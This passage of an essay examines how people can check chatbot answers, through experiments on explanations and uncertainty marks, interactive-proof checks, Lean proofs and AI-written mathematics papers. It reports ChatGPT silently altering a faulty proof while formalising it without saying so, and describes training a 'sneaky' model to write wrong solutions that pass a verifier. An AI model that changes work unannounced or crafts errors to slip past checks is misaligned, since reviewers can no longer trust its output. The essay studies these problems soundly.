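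Sources can help in this way only if they are accurate and relevant. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Show me the evidence* that Kim's team chose sources containing correct information, and that participants in that experiment opened a source only 22–28% of the time. If a quarter of readers open the source under a wrong answer and all of them discover the mistake, the share who accept that answer might fall from 60% to 45%. This improvement would disappear if the link led to a page that didn't settle the question, as happened with the legal research tools that cited real but irrelevant sources.

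Warren and colleagues suspect that the sources helped partly because they looked credible, not only because of what people read in them. If so, a wrong answer with an impressive link could mislead people who never open the link.

Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or missing. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the subject, as some did with the errors planted in Friedman and colleagues' experiment. But only three of the 12 explanations for Theta's wrong answers contained a contradiction, so this check wouldn't have helped with the other nine. Kim and colleagues' comparison also doesn't show how many correct answers people would reject because of a mistake in the explanation.

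Chenglei Si and colleagues ran an earlier, smaller fact-checking experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (2024). According to Kim and colleagues, it had only 16 participants in each condition and also found that explanations increased reliance on wrong answers and that inconsistencies could reduce that reliance. Si's team also used explanations that argued both for and against a claim, much like the two-sided explanations in the experiment by Palod and colleagues.

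### Putting the evidence next to the answer

If few people click on links, designers can put the evidence on the same page as the answer. Warren and colleagues did this in an experiment with 208 people, who each saw eight claims, such as that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. An AI had predicted whether each claim was true, and half of its predictions were wrong. Beside each prediction were two evidence documents that participants could click to open. They had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the prediction or do more research.

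One group saw an explanation of why the AI had reached its verdict. A second saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, for example because the two documents conflicted. A third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

| | Used correct predictions | Used wrong predictions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points |
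| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points |

People in all three groups told correct answers from wrong ones fairly well, and the explanations made no detectable difference. People's accuracy probably came mostly from the evidence. Participants reported basing 67.8% of their decisions on it, more than on any other kind of information, and only three people never opened a document. Of those without explanations, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Explanations seem to have replaced some of people's reading without changing their accuracy. That could help someone in a hurry, provided the explanations describe the documents correctly.

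These results fit the cost-benefit account well. Opening a document beside the claim takes less effort than following a link to another website, and far more people did it. But Warren and colleagues gave every group the evidence, so their experiment can't show how much the evidence helped people tell correct answers from wrong ones. They had also told participants to treat the documents as reasonably reliable, which readers can't assume about the documents a chatbot finds.

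Choosing to do more research is also different from rejecting a prediction. Someone who declined to use a correct prediction might have accepted it after another ten minutes of reading. The gap of about 37 points is therefore hard to compare with the 21-point gap in the experiment on exam problems, where people had to decide whether each answer was right.

The certainty percentages were less useful than the documents. The researchers had balanced the claims so that the AI was just as likely to be wrong when its certainty was high as when it was low. Participants couldn't know this, and they used 62.6% of the high-certainty predictions but only 46.5% of the low-certainty ones. Paying attention to the AI's certainty therefore couldn't help them find the correct answers in this experiment, though it could with a well-calibrated AI.

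Participants also used shortcuts when they read the evidence. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign that a document was credible. A document with statistics can still be wrong, so showing people evidence doesn't guarantee that they will assess it well.

### Clearer steps and marked doubts

When a problem comes with everything needed to solve it, as in school mathematics, there may be no outside evidence to look up, but designers can still make the steps easier to check. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, people who saw solutions as diagrams judged more of them correctly than people who read ordinary text. This does not clearly show that diagrams helped people tell correct solutions from wrong ones, because nine of each participant's ten solutions contained a mistake. Someone who called all ten wrong without reading them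 would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups.

People also had to say which step was wrong, and their answers are better evidence that the diagram helped. They identified the wrong step 85.2% of the time with the diagram and 66.1% with ordinary text. The solutions had between four and seven steps, so a random guess would be right at most about a quarter of the time. People were evidently finding the mistakes, not just becoming more suspicious. But each person saw only one correct solution, so we can learn little from the experiment about whether the diagram also helped people accept correct solutions.

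Another approach is to mark the parts of an answer the AI is unsure about, so that people know what to check. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no uncertainty marks, a second saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a score for each step of the argument, and a fourth saw individual words shaded red according to the model's uncertainty when it produced them. Participants could open links or search the web before deciding.

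| | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No marks | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the three kinds of mark made people more accurate. Shading the words made them agree with the AI about 6 points more often whether it was right or wrong, so it didn't help them tell correct answers from wrong ones. The score for the whole answer seems to have made them slightly worse at telling the two apart, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

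Part of the problem may be that a model's uncertainty about a word isn't the same as the chance that a statement is false. A model may assign similar probabilities to "often" and "usually" when either would be correct, and a very high probability to the name of the wrong drug. Readers who see a few red words may then conclude that the rest is correct. Villavicencio and colleagues also note that models often underestimate their own uncertainty, so better estimates might produce better results.

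People who saw scores for each step agreed with the AI about as often as those who saw no marks, but they did less checking of their own. They searched the web for about 25% of the questions, compared with 34% in the group without marks, and opened fewer links. One participant explained that the AI had already summarised the key information.

The woman can use confidence figures such as "90% certain" to decide which step of an explanation to look up first. But those figures come from the same model as the answer, so unless she also checks the leaflet, she is still relying on the chatbot alone for information about her medicines.

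## When can a user check an answer without trusting its source?

Some answers come with evidence that a user can check without relying on the chatbot. Suppose the woman with the two medicines asks for two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. If she tried the prime numbers in order herself, she would need 23 divisions to reach 83. If the chatbot answers "83 and 97", she can check it with one multiplication. The check works equally well whether she asked the chatbot that is right 95% of the time or the coin-toss one.

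The two numbers are a certificate, which is evidence that comes with an answer and that the user can check by a short, fixed procedure. Fok and Weld's path through the maze was another. The user knows the procedure beforehand, and if she follows it correctly, no wrong answer will pass. Given a page of fluent reasons for "81 and 99", she could still multiply the numbers, get 8,019, and see that the answer is wrong.

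Some correct answers don't come with an easy way to check them. Suppose the chatbot correctly says that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself. The user has no factors to multiply, so to confirm the answer by division, she would have to try all 24 primes up to 89. Prime numbers do have certificates, but checking one takes more work than a single multiplication. Sometimes one extra sentence is enough to make an answer easy to check, like the remark in the earlier profit problem that no unit earns more than 50.

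### Many small checks

Most long answers can't be verified with a single check, but a user may be able to make many small ones. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out how many checks she needs. They borrow from computer science the idea of an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying.

In their main example, a language model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it contains no conflicts. The organiser has limited time, so she proceeds as follows:

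1. Before the conversation starts, she lists everything the schedule must satisfy, such as that no speaker has two overlapping sessions. The schedule and the records of who is available stay fixed from then on.
2. She draws one requirement at random and asks the model for the entries that bear on it.
3. She compares those entries with the records. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, the check fails and she rejects the schedule at once.
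4. If the check passes, she draws again. She accepts the schedule once she has enough passes, and rejects it if she runs out of time first.

The model can't predict which requirement she will draw, and its replies can't change the list. She may ask it to explain an entry, but a reassuring explanation doesn't count towards acceptance.

To work out how many passes are enough, let *q* be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and *c* the lowest chance that she performs a check correctly. A false claim fails if she performs the check correctly and the check exposes the error, which has a chance of at least *c*(1 − *q*). The chance that a false claim passes one check is therefore at most

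1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

This allows for the worst case, in which every check she makes a mistake in comes out as a pass. After each pass she multiplies the bounds together, and she accepts the claim once the product falls to an error level she chose beforehand. Zhang and colleagues prove that her chance of ever accepting a false claim is no higher than that level, even if the model adapts its replies to all her questions so far.

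If a user wants an error level of at most 5%, the number of checks she needs depends on how reliable they are. If each check catches a false claim half the time and she never makes a mistake, each pass halves the bound on error. Four passes bring it to 6.25% and five to about 3.1%, so she needs five. If she performs checks correctly 90% of the time, each pass multiplies the bound by 1 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Five passes then leave it at 5.03%, so she needs six.

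Now suppose the schedule has ten requirements. It might violate only one of them, so a random draw is guaranteed only a one-in-ten chance of finding the conflict, and *q* is 0.9. She needs 29 random checks to pass, because 0.9²⁸ is about 5.2% and 0.9²⁹ about 4.7%. It would be better to check each requirement once, which takes ten checks and is certain to find any conflict if she makes no mistakes. If she makes mistakes 10% of the time, she could go through the list twice. She would then miss a single conflict about 1% of the time, if her mistakes are independent, after 20 checks instead of the 32 that random draws would need.

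Zhang and colleagues calculate that with 100 requirements and the same 90% reliability, the organiser would need more than 300 passes, when she might have time for only 20. Random checks are a poor way to find one bad item in a list, but they work much better when each check tests the whole answer.

One such check, named after Rūsiņš Freivalds, applies to the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. The user tosses a coin for each column of the claimed product and adds up the columns that come up heads. She then uses a shortcut to calculate what that total should be from the two original tables. If any entry in the product is wrong, the two totals differ for at least half of the possible coin-toss results. For tables with 100 rows and 100 columns, the full multiplication takes about 2 million arithmetic operations, while one check takes at most about 40,000. Five checks would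 meet the 5% target with a tenth of the operations.

### What the checks cost a correct answer

One failed check ends the review, so each additional check gives the user another chance to reject a true claim through her own error. The table shows how many passes she needs at the 5% level and the lowest chance that she accepts a true claim. It assumes that the model always supplies the right entries.

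| She performs a check correctly | Passes needed if a check catches half of false claims | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least | Passes needed if a check catches one in ten | Chance of accepting a true claim, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 5 | 100% | 29 | 100% |
| 99% of the time | 5 | 95% | 29 | 75% |
| 90% of the time | 6 | 53% | 32 | 3% |

When each check catches half of false claims, the user who is right 90% of the time needs only one more pass than a perfect user, but she may reject nearly half of the correct answers. Checks like these protect her against bad answers with fairly little effort. To avoid losing good ones, she has to be very reliable, or redo a failed check before rejecting an answer and count the whole procedure as one check when she estimates *c*.

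The 5% is her chance of accepting a claim if it is false, but the share of her accepted claims that are false still depends on the source, as it did with arguments that a reader could check only in part. Suppose one in 20 of a source's claims is true, and she accepts all the true ones and 5% of the false ones. About half of the claims she accepts will be false. If she instead requires each claim to pass ten checks, each of which catches half of the false claims that reach it, that share falls to about 2%. She can make up for a bad source with more checking, as long as the checks are good enough and she has the time.

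No human took part in the paper's simulations, so *c* remains an assumption. One language model defended an answer while another questioned it freely, without the random checks or the acceptance rule. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15% of its wrong ones. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was right. Probing questions seem to be a poor substitute for checks with a known chance of exposing an error.

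In the closest human evidence that Zhang and colleagues cite, from earlier experiments, each person judged a single step of a longer argument. Judgements of the same step varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Measuring people's average success at a check wouldn't show whether the guarantee holds, because it has to hold even when a model presents accurate information in a way that makes the check hard to carry out.

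### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Developers can also try to train models to write answers that are easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems that had known answers. They first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They judged the original model's solutions reliably, but became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

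The researchers then set up a game between two models. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions in either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. The helpful role earned rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and the sneaky role for wrong solutions that it accepted. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, so that it learned from the wrong ones the previous verifier had accepted.

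As the rounds went on, contractors judged the helpful solutions more accurately and quickly. By the end, people could check them about as easily as the original model's solutions, and far more of them were right. But fewer were right than when the researchers trained the model for correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

The training that made correct solutions easier to recognise also made the sneaky, incorrect ones harder to catch. Their mistakes became subtler, and people judged them less accurately, although that result comes from a pilot study whose design the researchers consider flawed. A user would benefit only if the company gave her the helpful version, and she might not be able to tell from the text which version had written it.

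The method worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. When the two were the same size, the prover's solutions were accurate but hard for people to read, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier like itself. These results come from 2024 models working on easy problems, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a current model would lose by being trained to write readable solutions.

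Other researchers have moved the check from training to the moment a user gets the answer. Zhang and colleagues describe "self-proving models", which Noga Amit and others first presented in 2024. A fixed, handwritten program questions the model about each answer before accepting it. Training affects how often the model can prove its correct answers, but the limit on how often the program accepts wrong ones must hold for any model. This is a stronger safeguard than a readable style, but it only works for questions for which someone can write such a program.

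### What is lost when an answer must be checkable

A model may give the right answer without being able to supply anything that proves it. *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap with Gemini 3.5 Flash on the 120 public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, such as "recolour every plus-shaped yellow cluster light blue", and the solver must apply that rule to a new grid. In one condition the model only had to produce the resulting grid, while in others it had to write a program, which anyone could run on the example pairs to see whether it reproduced them.

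The model solved 93 puzzles when it gave only the answer and 68 with the best method that required a program. It solved 28 puzzles only without a program and 7 only with one. The researchers had asked for programs in a special vocabulary of 91 functions. When they also allowed ordinary Python, the number it solved only without a program fell from 28 to 21. Answering without a program took about 17 calls to the model per puzzle, compared with about 8 for the best program method at its largest budget, so the extra calls may account for some of the gap.

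In 27 of the 28 cases, the model found a program that passed the check by reproducing every worked example but still got the new grid wrong. Running the program can show that it fits the examples, but a different rule may fit them too. In the terms used above, *c* was close to 1, because a computer ran the check, but *q* was high. The organiser could draw a fresh requirement each time, whereas rerunning the same program on the same examples provides no new evidence.

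The check was much better at preserving correct answers. In each condition, a user who rejected every program that failed an example would have lost a correct answer for the new grid on at most two puzzles.

A user would also have needed to be careful about the programs that passed. The model wrote up to 16 programs for each puzzle, and on 102–106 puzzles at least one of them fitted all the examples, but the programs the method submitted solved only 61–64. A passing program was right about 60% of the time, compared with 78% for the bare answers. In this experiment, users who insisted on a checkable answer would have got fewer correct answers and had less reason to trust a passing program than a bare answer.

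The researchers did find a way to reduce the number of model calls. The computer could run the programs without calling the model again, so they could stop as soon as they had two different programs that fitted the examples. At the largest budget, this saved between 38% and 49% of the permitted calls, with little or no loss in score. They could also combine and alter existing programs automatically, which solved about nine more puzzles without any more model calls. These results come from one model and one type of puzzle, and the computation needed could be very different where the check is stronger.

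### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

Mathematics has much stronger checks. In the programming language Lean, someone writes a mathematical statement and its proof, and a computer checks that each step follows from the ones before. Lean lets authors leave gaps in a proof by marking them with the word "sorry". If Lean accepts a proof with no gaps and no extra assumptions, the formal statement follows from Lean's basic rules, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. The reader has to trust Lean's checking program and her computer, but not the AI.

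A user who checks a proof with Lean still has to make sure that the formal statement means what she thinks it means. Suppose she wants to prove that every "balanced" number is even, but accidentally defines "balanced" so that no number qualifies. Lean will accept a very short proof, because there are no balanced numbers and therefore no odd ones. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that the numbers she had in mind are even.

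Mistakes in translating theorems into Lean are common enough to matter. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes translations of theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal. Researchers reviewed the translations by hand, and AI models then found mistakes in those for 11 of the papers, which the researchers confirmed and corrected. For another 7, the published theorem had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which it was false. The paper also reports that a larger collection of 3,604 formal statements had received 511 fixes of this kind by October 2026. Both collections contain statements for others to prove, and Lean would have accepted a correct proof of a mistranslated statement.

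A Lean proof also does not show that the argument in the accompanying text is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The theorem is that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. When they asked ChatGPT to write that argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. A user who knew only that her proof had "passed Lean" would wrongly conclude that her argument was sound.

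In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations together with a Lean version, and Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the two. One estimate is stronger in the written proof than in the Lean code, and the code reaches another bound by a substantially different argument. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have come up with two distinct proofs. If Hansen is right, mathematicians can rely on the theorem while the written proof that supposedly explains it still awaits ordinary review.

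### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's later release mixed checked and unchecked results on a much larger scale. On 6 October 2026, the company published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs. In August, by contrast, OpenAI had released solutions to ten long-standing problems, all with Lean proofs, and Quartz reported that none of them contained a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing part of a proof.

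Two of the 722 manuscripts could both be correct when only the first has a Lean proof. A mathematician could use the first theorem without trusting OpenAI by reading its formal statement, including the definitions it depends on, and running Lean. To use the second, she would have to work through the proof or estimate how often manuscripts of this kind are right. If 90% of them are, she should be 90% confident in this one. If her work depends on three such theorems and their errors are independent, the chance that all three hold is 73%.

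Errors in the release spread this way. A day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a wrong sign. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, which cites a report by Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI said it had found the problem in an internal audit, and it revised 14 more manuscripts. If the argument had been faithfully written in Lean, the proof check would have failed at the wrong sign.

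Only three of the 722 papers have been withdrawn, but this is weak evidence that the rest are correct, because experts have not read them all. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* points out that reviewing hundreds of papers takes time. Some are also very hard to read. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), written by a mathematician, describes a senior colleague who couldn't make sense of the paper on one of his favourite problems. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of them relevant and only one verified in Lean.

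By late November, mathematicians had found further errors that invalidated the conclusions of some manuscripts, which OpenAI then corrected. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worried about the results without Lean proofs, which were more than half. I think his estimate is a reasonable basis for deciding which manuscripts to read, but a mathematician shouldn't build on an unchecked one just because most of the others are probably right.

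An AI reviewing tool called OSVerify checked another set of OpenAI's work, eleven preprints on central problems in mathematics, and found a significant mistake in every one. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), the paper on the tool, reports that human experts confirmed the mistakes. But the main conclusions survived revision, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). A reader who had found one of these mistakes would have had good reason to reject the proof, but would probably have been wrong to conclude that the theorem was false.

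The same notes describe an error that AI reviewers missed twelve times in a row. It was in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, which had been open for over 55 years. Several leading models checked the draft over twelve rounds and found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found the error, which affected three places. If each round had had an independent 50% chance of catching it, all twelve would have missed it only about once in 4,000 times. More likely, the models shared a blind spot or had little chance of catching this error. A long run of approvals from AI reviewers doesn't show that a proof is correct, because nobody knows what *q* is.

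A reader has even less to go on when the proof is secret. On 26 October, OpenAI said that its model had solved part of another famous problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically well founded. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The claim may well be true, but until the committee publishes the proof, outsiders can judge the claim only by OpenAI's record, much as the woman judges a bare "no" by the chatbot's record.

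Unchecked manuscripts can still be useful as a source of ideas. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) searched 38 of the 372 groups for new lemmas and constructions and deferred checking whether they were valid. A mathematician who borrows an idea and proves her own result with it no longer depends on the manuscript. She is like the woman who doesn't believe the chatbot but rings her pharmacist because of its answer.

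### Questions without a certificate

Few everyday answers can be checked as rigorously as a Lean proof, but some are easy to check, whatever the user thinks of the chatbot. She can add up a budget, test a completed sudoku against the rules, or see whether the times of two trains leave her ten minutes to change. If the chatbot quotes a contract, she can search the contract for the sentence.

Each check covers only part of what she may want to know. The timetable can be out of date, and the sentence may mean something else in context. Some answers are also easier to refute than to confirm. If the chatbot lists a flight as the cheapest, she can refute that by finding one cheaper ticket, but to confirm it she would have to search every airline and website.

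Users have no short procedure for checking the answers to many other questions, such as whether a mole is harmless, whether a back operation will help, what two people said in an unrecorded meeting, or whether house prices will fall next year. Next year's prices will settle the last question, but too late for someone who has to decide now whether to sell. The method of Zhang and colleagues needs a claim that is definitely true or false, so they also exclude preferences, creative work and contested judgements. A parent who asks "Which of these schools would suit my daughter?" has no list of requirements to sample at random unless she first decides what matters to her and turns the question into smaller ones about travel times or class sizes.

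The question about the two medicines has a definite answer, but the evidence for it comes from laboratory work and patients. If the chatbot quotes a warning from the leaflet, the woman can find the sentence in a few seconds, however unreliable the chatbot is. Finding it confirms only that the manufacturer warns against the combination.

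## What does a correct answer leave out if the user only accepts it?

Once the woman has found the warning in the leaflet, her belief is true and no longer depends on the chatbot. But if her sister asks why the two medicines don't mix, she can only say that the manufacturer warns against it. Some philosophers think she still lacks something valuable that more certainty wouldn't give her.

### Seeing how the facts fit together

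A user who only accepts a correct answer lacks understanding, in Kvanvig's sense of a grasp of how her beliefs fit together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that understanding, unlike knowledge, comes in degrees.

If she learns that one drug blocks the liver enzyme that breaks down the other, and grasps what follows, she can work out that taking the tablets a few hours apart won't help if the enzyme stays blocked all day. She can also see why her doctor might replace the second drug with one that leaves the body through the kidneys. Someone who has only the "no" would have to ask about each separately. The chatbot could tell her about the enzyme too, but if she couldn't use this to answer either question, she would gain another true belief but hardly any understanding.

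So far, understanding looks like a good way to get more true beliefs, which a veritist can accept. Pritchard values it for a different reason. He regards understanding as an achievement, a success that comes from a person's own ability, and many philosophers think achievements are worth having for their own sake. An archer who hits the target through skill has achieved something that an archer who hits it by luck hasn't. Morris's knowledge of the way to the Sears Tower was mostly the passer-by's achievement. Defenders of this view can admit that some achievements are worth very little, so it doesn't follow that the woman should spend her evening reading about enzymes.

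Berit Brogaard objects that Kvanvig's comparison is unfair, because knowing a whole subject requires beliefs that fit together, just as understanding it does. If Brogaard is right, the woman has less than a pharmacist mainly because she knows one fact about drugs and the pharmacist knows thousands of connected ones. Additional correct answers could then make up much of the difference if she saw how they were connected.

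Catherine Elgin's work suggests that counting correct answers can fail to measure understanding. Scientists know that no real gas obeys the ideal gas law exactly, but the law helped them understand how real gases behave. Likewise, a chatbot might compare the liver enzyme to a single supermarket till with a growing queue. This is false as a description of a liver, but it could help the woman more than a correct sentence full of terms she doesn't know.

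Philosophers also disagree about whether someone can understand something by luck. Suppose the coin-toss chatbot happens to produce the right explanation, and the woman grasps it. Kvanvig allows that she could understand the interaction even though luck prevents her from knowing about it. Stephen Grimm and Paulina Sliwa think that luck rules out understanding whenever it rules out knowledge. Pritchard would allow understanding if she had happened to pick the one sound source among many bad ones, but not if a mistake had produced the right explanation by coincidence.

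### Most knowledge is second-hand

Accepting a correct answer doesn't seem to always involve a serious loss, since people do it constantly. The philosopher John Hardwig's 1985 article *Epistemic Dependence* discusses a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, so each had to rely on the others' work. If people could know only what they had the evidence for themselves, nobody would know the result. Hardwig concluded that it is often rational to defer to experts whose reasons one can't follow, and sometimes irrational to insist on thinking for oneself.

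This is convincing about knowledge, but it doesn't show that understanding passes between people in the same way. A physicist who built the detector may understand the detector and simply accept her colleagues' calculations. It does suggest that going without understanding is normal and often sensible. If a correct answer takes two minutes to get and an hour to understand, then in two hours the woman could collect 60 correct answers or understand two. She would be foolish to insist on understanding the answer to every question about train times and tax forms.

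The patient can also benefit from someone else's understanding. If her dose changes, her pharmacist can tell whether the old warning still applies. In the physics experiment, too, each researcher understood part of the work. Hardwig's argument is therefore less reassuring when nobody understands the answer.

### A proof that nobody can follow

In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek used a computer to solve a problem about colouring the whole numbers red or blue so that no three numbers with *a*² + *b*² = *c*², such as 3, 4 and 5, all have the same colour. They showed that this is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not for the numbers up to 7,825. The proof of impossibility took up about 200 terabytes, so a computer can check it but no person could read it in a lifetime.

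A mathematician can be at least as certain of this result as of a long proof that a few colleagues have read. But the proof works by ruling out an enormous number of cases, and it doesn't show her why the limit is 7,824 instead of, say, 10,000. It also doesn't give her a method she could adapt to three colours.

A smaller example shows what she is missing. A whole number is divisible by 9 exactly when the sum of its digits is. One person accepts this because a machine has checked a proof. Another sees that 10, 100 and 1,000 are each one more than a multiple of 9, so replacing each with 1 doesn't change the remainder on division by 9. Both are certain of the rule, but the second person can also see that it works for 3, because 10 is one more than a multiple of 3, and why it fails for 7.

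Certainty and understanding are therefore different. Mathematicians would still welcome a short, readable proof of the colouring result, even though they don't need it to be convinced that the result is true. A veritist can reply that they want it for the further theorems it might lead to. To test this reply, we can imagine a machine that also answers every further question correctly, with a proof each time. Many people feel that a mathematician who could only collect its answers would still be missing something. The example is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't share that feeling.

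Carter and Pritchard describe a similar gap between knowing facts and having a skill. In their example, an expert guitarist tells an amateur how to play a difficult riff. The amateur now knows that this is the way to play it but still can't play it. If people ask a chatbot because they want to learn to do something, a correct answer may leave out most of what they wanted.

### The same facts as links or as a summary

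Experiments can test whether people learn less when they receive a finished answer, though they can't settle whether understanding is worth having for its own sake. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 participants. *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the main ones. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. They learned about the subject from either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote advice for the friend.

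Melumad acknowledges in an article for ScienceAlert that the people who used ChatGPT might have written worse advice simply because it gave them less varied information. She and Yun therefore ran a second experiment in which 1,979 people could type only one query, and everyone got the same facts, either from a set of linked websites or from a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, but some saw ordinary links and others saw its AI-generated overview.

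Across these experiments, people who read summaries spent less time learning and said they had learned fewer new things. They also put less thought into their advice and felt that it was less their own. According to the press release reprinted in *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article* (Price, 2025), their advice was shorter, referred to fewer facts and was more like other participants' advice. These differences appeared even when the facts were identical. In a further experiment, 1,501 people rated the advice without knowing how the writers had learned about the subject. They found the advice based on summaries less helpful and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it.

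Because the facts were the same, errors in the summaries can't explain the result. This makes the second experiment the most relevant here, but it has several limits. Melumad and Yun measured what people said they had learned, how long they spent and what they wrote, but didn't test whether they could answer new questions about gardens. Someone may write three lines of advice because she knows little or because she doesn't feel like writing more, and Hedrih points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. An experiment with almost 2,000 people in two groups can also usually detect a difference of about an eighth of a standard deviation, so the effect could be small even if the result is clear.

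Both groups also accepted what they read. The people with links took the word of whoever wrote the websites, without growing vegetables to check it. Unlike the other group, though, they had to select facts and put them together. If this work is what produces understanding, the experiment supports Kvanvig's emphasis on how beliefs fit together, but it doesn't show that relying on others' word is the problem.

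### What people remember and can do

Other researchers have tested people afterwards, and some have found that people learned more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words. All could use an introductory text and the internet, and a randomly chosen group could also use AI. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help.

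Students without AI answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and those with access to it scored 6.7 percentage points higher (about a third of a question, or 0.27 standard deviations). A week later, the advantage was still 5.1 points. Only about 68% of the students with access used AI, so if access helped only those who used it, their initial gain was about 10 points. In the second session, everyone also wrote another essay without AI, and the group that had used it earlier wrote more clearly and kept closer to the question.

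This contradicts Melumad and Yun less directly than it may seem to. The students had a text to read as well as a chatbot, and their pay depended on how well they did. They most often asked the AI to explain concepts, and those with access spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching. Many of them were therefore doing more than accepting an answer.

Contractor and Reyes also compared students who mainly asked for explanations with students who mainly had the AI do the work. The first group kept its gains on the test. The second group wrote better essays while it had the AI, but that improvement had disappeared a week later. However, the students chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn.

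Researchers have sometimes found clear losses when they had the AI do more of the work. *Learning and Engaging With AI* (Marois, Lavallée and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Ju in which people read an article, summarised it and answered five questions from memory. Those who had an AI help write the summary recalled 25.1% less than those who wrote it alone, even though both groups had the article. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned to use an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant did substantially worse on a later test taken without it.

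Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found something similar in Turkish high-school mathematics classes. Students who practised with an ordinary version of GPT-4, which would give them the answers, later did worse without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints written with teachers' help largely avoided this loss. But the ordinary version also got many of the problems wrong, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of correct answers.

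Marois and colleagues' own experiment was closer to everyday use. Sixty people used either a chatbot or a web search to write short answers to 12 questions, such as what threatens sea turtles. Those with the chatbot could also check its answers online. About half an hour after finishing, everyone took a surprise memory test. The groups reported different levels of effort but remembered about equally well. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations. It also tested memory for single facts, and a person can remember that fishing harms turtles without understanding how.

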